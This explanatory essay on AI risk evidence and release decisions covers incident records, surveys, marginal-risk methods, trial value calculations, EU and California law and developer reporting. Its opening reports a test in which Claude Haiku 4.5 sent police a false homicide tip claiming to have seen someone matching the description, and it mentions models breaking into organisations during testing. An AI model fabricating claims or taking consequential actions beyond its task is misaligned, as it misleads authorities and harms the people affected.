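Incident records include only incidents that somebody has noticed. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and carried out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area. The page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out sending forms.

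Landymore's *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. The company told the police nine days later, on 7 October. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had known nothing about it until then. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

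Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having "minimal real-world impact". That seems right for the tip, but the lack of impact is also one reason it took so long to find. No detective followed it up, so nobody had cause to complain. The police had the tip but couldn't tell that an AI had written it. Anthropic could have found out, but it hadn't looked. Detection should have been fairly easy, because the company was running the test itself. If a member of the public had done the same thing with an open-weight model, the developer might have had no record to search.

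Other incidents took about as long to become public. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* describes break-ins from as early as April that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July.

Delays like these weaken a staged release. Suppose a developer gives a model to 10,000 people and multiplies access by ten every 30 days if it has learned of no serious incident. If a serious incident occurs on the first day and the developer learns of it 81 days later, it will already have expanded access twice, to a million people. Because a month without known incidents would be weak evidence that the model is safe, the developer would have to wait longer between steps or search actively for problems, for example by checking a random sample of the model's actions every day.

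### Asking people directly

Surveys solve part of the denominator problem because they also reach people to whom nothing dramatic has happened. JCOTS cites a 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center in which about half of American adults said they used chatbots and 14% said they used them for companionship or emotional support. In a British survey by the AI Security Institute, around a third of respondents had used AI chatbots for emotional support in the past year. These figures differ partly because the surveys used different questions in different countries. Both are compatible with the much lower 1.9% of ChatGPT messages that concern relationships and personal reflection, because the surveys measure the share of people rather than messages. Someone who asks for comfort once and for help with spreadsheets 99 times is included in the survey figures, even though only 1% of their messages in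 the logs are requests for comfort.

A large share of professionals can report seeing a behaviour that is uncommon among their clients. JCOTS cites an American Psychological Association survey in which 39% of psychologists had patients who used AI to diagnose themselves. If each psychologist saw 50 patients and only 1% of patients did this, about 39% of psychologists would have at least one such patient (1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39).

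Surveys show benefits much more clearly than incident records do. Suppose scientists in a survey estimate that AI saves them an average of seven hours a week. If the estimate is right, that is a large benefit, equal to 17.5% of a 40-hour week, compared with the 1.4–2.2% of working time that American workers in general have reported saving.

To report time saved, each scientist has to guess how long the same work would have taken without AI. People may remember when a model wrote their code in a minute and forget the afternoon they spent looking for its mistake. They may also count time saved on work they would never have attempted otherwise. Saved hours do not necessarily lead to more science. If AI suggests hypotheses faster than a laboratory can test them, the backlog grows, and the benefit of the extra ideas depends on somebody having the time and equipment to test them. A randomised rollout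 among laboratories that counted completed experiments would measure AI's effect on research much better.

Surveys can also reach teenagers, who are partly missing from ChatGPT's published usage data. JCOTS reports that 31% of American teenagers expect chatbots to have a positive effect on society, 26% expect a negative one, and 34% expect the good and bad effects to be equal. These opinions about society don't show how chatbots have affected the teenagers themselves.

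Researchers could instead survey young people about whether they use AI as a friend and how lonely they feel. Users might be lonelier than non-users even if AI made nobody lonelier. Suppose that 20 of every 100 young people are already lonely, and that half of the lonely ones and 30% of the others use AI as a friend. That makes 34 users, of whom 10 (29%) are lonely, compared with 10 of the 66 non-users (15%). Users are about twice as likely to be lonely, only because lonely people are more inclined to try it. If AI then cured the loneliness of one of those 10 users, 26% of users would still be lonely, and a survey would still show a link between AI friendship and loneliness. It could also show this link if AI friendship made some people lonelier. The randomised block on AI assistants gives some support to that possibility, but it covered every use of AI, not only friendship.

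## Weighing costs and benefits in a release decision

A developer with trial results, usage records and case reports still has to use them to decide whether to release a model. The evidence will have gaps, and the people who would gain from a release may not be the ones it would harm. In 2022, Bergman and colleagues proposed a framework of eight things for a research team to work through before it releases a conversational model. They illustrate it with two imaginary cases. In one, researchers want to publish the weights of a model with several billion parameters, trained mostly on English conversations from the internet. In the other, they also want to offer a small public demonstration on a website.

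| Element | Publishing the weights | Small public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Let other researchers reproduce and extend the work | Study how people talk to the model, or show the public its limits |
| Audience | Size hard to predict; mostly people with technical skills | Size under the team's control; people who may expect too much |
| Envisioned impact | Review the effects of similar models, and imagine how a product could misuse this one | Review the effects of similar models, and ask whom the demo might fail |
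| Investigation | Estimate how often the model behaves badly | Also try it on a small group that resembles the audience |
| Wider viewpoints | Consult outside researchers and advocacy groups | Also consult test users and experts who can speak for social groups |
| Policies | Restrictive licence, access on request, or staged release | Age limit, password, cap on users, power to cut off access |
| Transparency | Publish a model card with technical details and known harms | Tell users in plain words that it is an AI and who runs it |
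| Feedback | Ask for reports on a public page | Put a report button in the demo |

The form of release changes nearly every answer. For example, if the team supplies the weights on request, it keeps some control over who gets them, but someone has to review every application.

The framework is most useful for finding problems that a team would otherwise overlook. It is much weaker on measurement. Its main suggested test measures how often the model behaves inappropriately, which doesn't show how users are affected. Bergman and colleagues accept that a team can't always estimate impact accurately, and they leave each team to work out how to investigate benefits. They also give no rule for combining the answers from the eight steps, so two careful teams could complete them all and reach opposite decisions.

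### Gains and losses that fall in different places

Bergman and colleagues use their example of a companion chatbot for lonely people to explain why combining the answers is difficult. One reason is that values can conflict. A company might weaken its privacy protections to collect more intimate conversations and train a chatbot that better relieves loneliness, but its users would lose privacy. Even when values don't conflict directly, promoting each one takes staff and money that could go to the others.

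Harms and benefits can also fall on different people. If the chatbot comforts millions and harms a few, a utilitarian will probably approve of releasing it, while someone who puts individual rights first may not.

Finally, the same person may benefit now and be harmed later. A user might enjoy a chatbot that always says what they want to hear, then regret using it a year later. Bergman and colleagues ask whether such a product should be regulated like a drug or whether people should decide for themselves. They suggest that well-chosen defaults can ease the conflict. For example, a chatbot could be frank unless the user asks for encouragement. In the four-week friendliness trial, some people enjoyed the chatbot less over time but grew sadder at the thought of losing it, which suggests that this conflict is real for them.

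Panels with different members could also reach different decisions from the same evidence. Bergman and colleagues cite research showing that white men often give unusually low estimates of risk, and that people generally react more strongly to bad events than to good ones.

### Compared with what?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a method for estimating the counterfactual harm from publishing a model's weights. They define marginal risk as the extra risk from a release compared with existing technology, closed models or another suitable reference point. Their method has six steps:

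1. Name the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the model.
3. List the existing defences, such as spam filters against fraudulent emails.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily people could strengthen the defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A risk assessment can reach a different conclusion if it doesn't compare the model with what is already available. Kapoor and colleagues describe a 2023 MIT study of what someone who wanted to make a pandemic virus could learn from open models. The study recommended against letting model weights spread, but it did not compare the models with the internet. Two later studies, by RAND and OpenAI, made that comparison, and neither found that people with a language model did significantly better than people with only the internet.

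Kapoor and colleagues applied their method to two threats. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people and low for automated searches for software flaws. The second judgement was soon out of date, since two years later Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding such flaws. Kapoor and colleagues had warned that a low marginal risk today doesn't prove the risk will stay low.

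The answer also depends on the baseline. A developer can compare its new model with a world without modern AI, with its own previous model or with its competitors' models. If each new model raises some risk by 5% over the last one, no single release looks alarming, but after 20 releases the risk is about 2.7 times as high. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that small marginal risks could add up in this way until somebody releases an unacceptably dangerous model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies were inconsistent about which baseline they used. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some companies' policies allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

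Measuring risk against a fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, would show how much it has accumulated. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that this matters most for open weights, because a developer can't withdraw them if the total risk turns out to be too high.

Another option is to set an absolute limit on how often failures may happen. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, give the example of US aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Chatbots have no comparable limit, and a developer would struggle to show that it had met one. By the rule of three, it would need about three billion conversations without a failure to show a failure rate below one in a billion.

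### Marginal risk when nobody means any harm

Kapoor and colleagues designed their method for intentional misuse, so its first step is to identify the attacker. When a chatbot slowly makes its users more dependent or more certain of false beliefs, there is no attacker. The other steps still make sense. A developer can ask how many people were already lonely or misinformed, and which defences they had, such as friends, doctors and second opinions.

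However, the chatbot may weaken those defences, so a developer can't assume that they will stay as strong as they were before the release. A spam filter works just as well after the release of a new language model, unless the model writes emails that get past it. But a friend can't correct someone's false belief if the person has stopped confiding in friends. The experiment that blocked people's AI assistants found that participants met more people in person without AI.

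Comparing a chatbot with its rivals can also leave most of a large harm uncounted. Suppose five similar chatbots have 100 million users each, and each makes 1% of its users lonelier, for a total of five million people. If one company withdrew its chatbot, 95% of its users might switch to a rival with the same effect, in which case the withdrawal would spare only 50,000 people. All five companies could make this calculation, and their figures would add up to only 250,000 of the five million. The calculation is right for each company's decision, but only a rule that applied to all five could prevent most of the harm.

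Outcomes that nobody has observed yet are also hard to compare. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to compare an AI system with the process it replaces when the right answers arrive late or can't be known. This could suit a company that replaces its telephone advisers with a chatbot. It is harder to apply to a companion chatbot, because the chatbot may replace a phone call to a sister, an evening of television or nothing in particular.

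Even a good comparison of costs and benefits can go out of date after release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that people can train a published model further and weaken its safeguards, and recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation. For a hosted chatbot, sensible triggers would include a new memory feature or a sudden change in who uses the chatbot.

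### What a trial is worth

Kapoor and colleagues say that their method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the benefits of release against the risks or account for the downsides of not releasing it. A simple calculation can do both.

Suppose a developer thinks its new model has an 80% chance of being benign and a 20% chance of causing some slow harm. Releasing it is worth +1 per user if it is benign and −3 if it is harmful. The expected value of immediate release is then 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 per user. The developer could instead run a trial first and cancel the release if the trial reveals the harm.

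| Decision | If the model is benign | If it is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release immediately | +1 | −3 | 0.2 |
| Trial that always catches the harm | +1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Trial that catches it half the time | +1 | −1.5 on average | 0.5 |
| Trial that ends before the harm appears | +1 | −3 | 0.2 |

If s is the probability that the trial catches a real harm, the value before any cost of delay is

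V = 0.2 + 0.6 × s

A trial that ends before the harm could appear has s = 0 and provides no evidence about that harm, even with a million participants. It may also make the developer overconfident. If the chance that the model is harmful is 20% before the trial, a clean result lowers it to about 11% when the trial catches half of all harms, but leaves it at 20% when the trial could not have caught the harm.

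A trial also shortens the time the model is in use. If the model would otherwise be in use for two years and its effects build up evenly, a three-month trial removes an eighth of its value. The perfect trial is then worth 0.7 and the one that catches half of harms about 0.44, so both are still much better than immediate release. The trial that ends too early is worth 0.175, slightly worse than not running it. The perfect trial could take up to 18 months before immediate release became the better choice.

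The developer could also release the model immediately, watch for harm and withdraw it if necessary. If the developer always notices the harm and withdraws the model after nine months, the harm from a harmful model falls from 3 to 3 × 9/24 = 1.125 per user. The expected value is then 0.8 − 0.2 × 1.125, or about 0.58, which is higher than for the three-month trial that catches half of harms but lower than for the trial that catches them all. This works only if withdrawing the model stops the harm. If the weights are open, people can keep using their copies, and the expected value goes back to 0.2.

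For long chains of consequences, s is the most important number and usually the lowest. In the example of patients with back pain, a few weeks of use might show that they worry more and ask for more scans, but the hospital's longer waiting times might take a year to appear. A three-month trial could not detect the longer waiting times directly, but it could detect the harm indirectly by measuring the worry.

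Many early signs, though, are false alarms. The Replika users' stronger desire for company, for instance, had faded by the third week of that trial. If cancelling releases because of an early sign stops half of harmful models but also 40% of benign ones, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.18, which is worse than releasing immediately. The developer should then investigate further rather than cancel the release.

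The result is also very sensitive to the original estimate of risk. If the chance of harm were 25% instead of 20%, immediate release would be worth nothing, and above 25% it would do more harm than good. An estimate from a chain of five uncertain links can't distinguish 20% from 25%, so it would be a mistake to release a model because this calculation came out at 0.2. The calculation is better for comparing ways to gather evidence, because a trial that can catch the harm stays valuable over a wide range of assumptions.

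### Learning from use

OpenAI has argued that developers should release models gradually and learn from how people use them, because laboratory testing cannot predict all the good and bad uses. Much of the evidence supports this. Real people got far worse medical results from chatbots than simulated patients did, and the limited release of Claude Mythos Preview showed that repairing software flaws was slower than finding them. Gradual release also gives schools, doctors and employers time to adapt.

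The main objection to gradual release is that it exposes users to the harms the developer is trying to learn about, often without their knowing that they are part of a test. Developers also learn only about what they measure, as OpenAI found with its flattering GPT-4o update. Gradual release therefore works best for a hosted model whose harms appear quickly and whose developer is actively looking for them. Learning from use is a poor reason to publish weights, since the developer can't act on what it learns.

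### Waiting for evidence

Bergman and colleagues recall that the Google researchers behind Meena, a 2020 chatbot, gave safety challenges as a reason not to release it. The case for waiting is that some harms are irreversible, and that the developer, which profits from the release, should have to show that the model is safe. It could do this with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers use safety cases for mature technologies, but Ziosi and colleagues caution that they are less valuable when risks are numerous, poorly defined or hard to model. The slow effects of chatbots fit all three descriptions, so a safety case may be less useful for assessing them.

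Waiting also affects some people more than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a company that withholds a model which could help both attackers and defenders, as in computer security. Each group may obtain a substitute elsewhere. If a group does so at a constant rate λ per year, the share still without one after t years is

e^(−λt)

In Commey's baseline, λ, the yearly rate at which a group finds a substitute for a withheld model, is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, who have fewer resources. After one year, 39% of these attackers and 50% of the defenders would still have no substitute, so withholding the model would hold back the defenders more. Withholding it could still stop nearly all casual attackers, who may have no other way to get such a model, so the defenders' disadvantage doesn't prove that the company should release it. Commey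 also finds that each of the four release policies in the analysis is best under some assumptions.

The same reasoning applies to ordinary users. People who already have a good chatbot lose little if a slightly better one arrives six months late, but those whose language the existing chatbots handle badly might lose a great deal.

Holding a model back "until the evidence is in" can also become an indefinite delay unless the developer says what evidence it is waiting for. Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, recommends writing down if-then commitments in advance. Carlini might, for example, support publishing weights as long as the models can't easily help someone make something as harmful as a nuclear weapon. For harm that develops slowly, a developer could commit to removing the responsible feature if users are lonelier than a control group after three months by more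 than a stated amount. Such commitments make it harder to explain away an inconvenient result, though they can't cover harms that nobody has thought of.

Carlini works at Anthropic and acknowledges a financial interest in the success of language models, but the essay is mostly about their harms. Carlini compares critics of AI to two groups of protesters at a coal plant, one worried about soot and the other about climate change. Carlini thinks both groups are right, and that researchers should work on present and future harms together. Carlini answers "I don't know" to the question in the essay's title.

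That is a reasonable answer for the technology as a whole, but a developer with a finished model has to decide whether to release it. Safety research may also be slow to help. Carlini looked through the papers at a 2025 conference on language models and estimated that about 80% aimed to improve the models, while only 10–20% had anything to do with safety.

### Objections to a single sum

Another objection is that nobody should add up the harms and benefits at all. Suppose a companion chatbot has two versions, each with a million users. The first gives every user a benefit of 1 but does 500 units of harm to each of 1,000 users, for a net benefit of 500,000. The second gives every user a benefit of 0.4 and harms nobody, for a net benefit of 400,000. The first version has the higher total, but the 1,000 people it badly harms gain nothing from the extra benefit to the others and never agreed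 to the exchange.

Ziosi and colleagues note that the harms of advanced AI, which include financial losses, injuries, loss of trust and violations of rights, may have no common unit. They add that cost-benefit analysis works poorly for harms that nobody can quantify. Harms that are hard to measure can easily end up being counted as zero.

The reply is that refusing to add up costs and benefits doesn't avoid the trade-off. A developer that withholds the first version also leaves a million people without its comfort, and some of them may be desperate. A strict ban on harming anyone would rule out almost every useful product, including most medicines. Ziosi and colleagues mention that established risk management sometimes allows a new risk if it reduces risk elsewhere by at least as much.

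Bergman and colleagues describe a heuristic called value dams and flows that offers a compromise. It first rules out any option that even a small share of people strongly oppose (the dams), then favours the remaining options that many people value (the flows). In the example, a limit on serious harm would remove the first version, and the developer could then compare the others by summing their costs and benefits. The developer shouldn't be the only one to set the limit on serious harm.

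### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act and California's two main laws on these models mostly require developers to assess certain risks, publish information and report incidents. They don't require developers to show that a model's benefits outweigh its harms.

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks to society and report serious incidents. A code of practice describes how companies can comply. According to Ziosi and colleagues, companies that follow it are expected to apply risk thresholds with a safety margin for uncertainty and to give their reasons for going ahead with a release. The code includes harmful manipulation among its risks, so it covers at least some of the ways a chatbot might change its users' beliefs.

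The European Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff.

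The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The Act also requires chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI. The Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists this among the duties that took effect in August. This disclosure should prevent some deception, but it will do little about slow effects, because people can become attached to something they know is a chatbot.

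California passed separate laws on frontier models and companion chatbots in 2025, and both took effect in January 2026. The frontier law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that made ten million people slightly worse at judging their own ideas would not meet this definition, because the harm would not come from a single incident.

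The companion law, SB 243, addresses the problem more directly. Operators must have a procedure for conversations about suicide, and must remind users they know to be children at least every three hours to take a break. From July 2027, they must also report each year how many times they referred users to a crisis service. These figures will show how often chatbots made referrals, but not how the referrals affected users.

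### What developers publish

Developers can publish more than the law requires, but most publish little about the social effects of their models. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 183 later sources, mostly from outside researchers. They scored how much detail each gave on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. A score of 0 meant no reported evaluation, 1 a vague mention, and 3 enough detail to understand the result properly.

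The developers' reports scored 0.72 on average, and the outside evaluations scored 2.62. The comparison is somewhat unfair to developers because Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for these topics. Each study therefore covered at least one of them, whereas a developer scored zero for every topic it left out. Still, the developers' average is low, since it is below the score for a vague mention.

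Some companies used to report more. Meta published detailed results on bias for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but mentioned bias only vaguely for Llama 4 in 2025. Reporting on environmental impact also fell sharply across the industry after the third quarter of 2023. The same companies had published such results before, so the difficulty of producing them can't fully explain the decline. An employee of one developer told the researchers that companies often run these evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The researchers interviewed only a few people, so this may not be true of every company.

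Outsiders can make up for some of the missing information by testing a model for bias themselves, but they can't find out how many people labelled its training data or what those people earned unless the developer tells them. Only about 12% of the developers' reports included any information about this labour.

Reuel and colleagues measured how detailed the reports were, not the quality of the evaluations. They also left out effects on people and society, such as changes in trust or inequality, because these depend on how people use a model. The low scores therefore apply to the topics a developer can study most easily before release. Developers have since published some evidence about users, such as OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour and Anthropic's study of disempowerment, but neither company has to repeat these studies for its next model. It would help if every release report stated which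 alternative the developer compared the model with, how long it followed users, and what result would have stopped the release.
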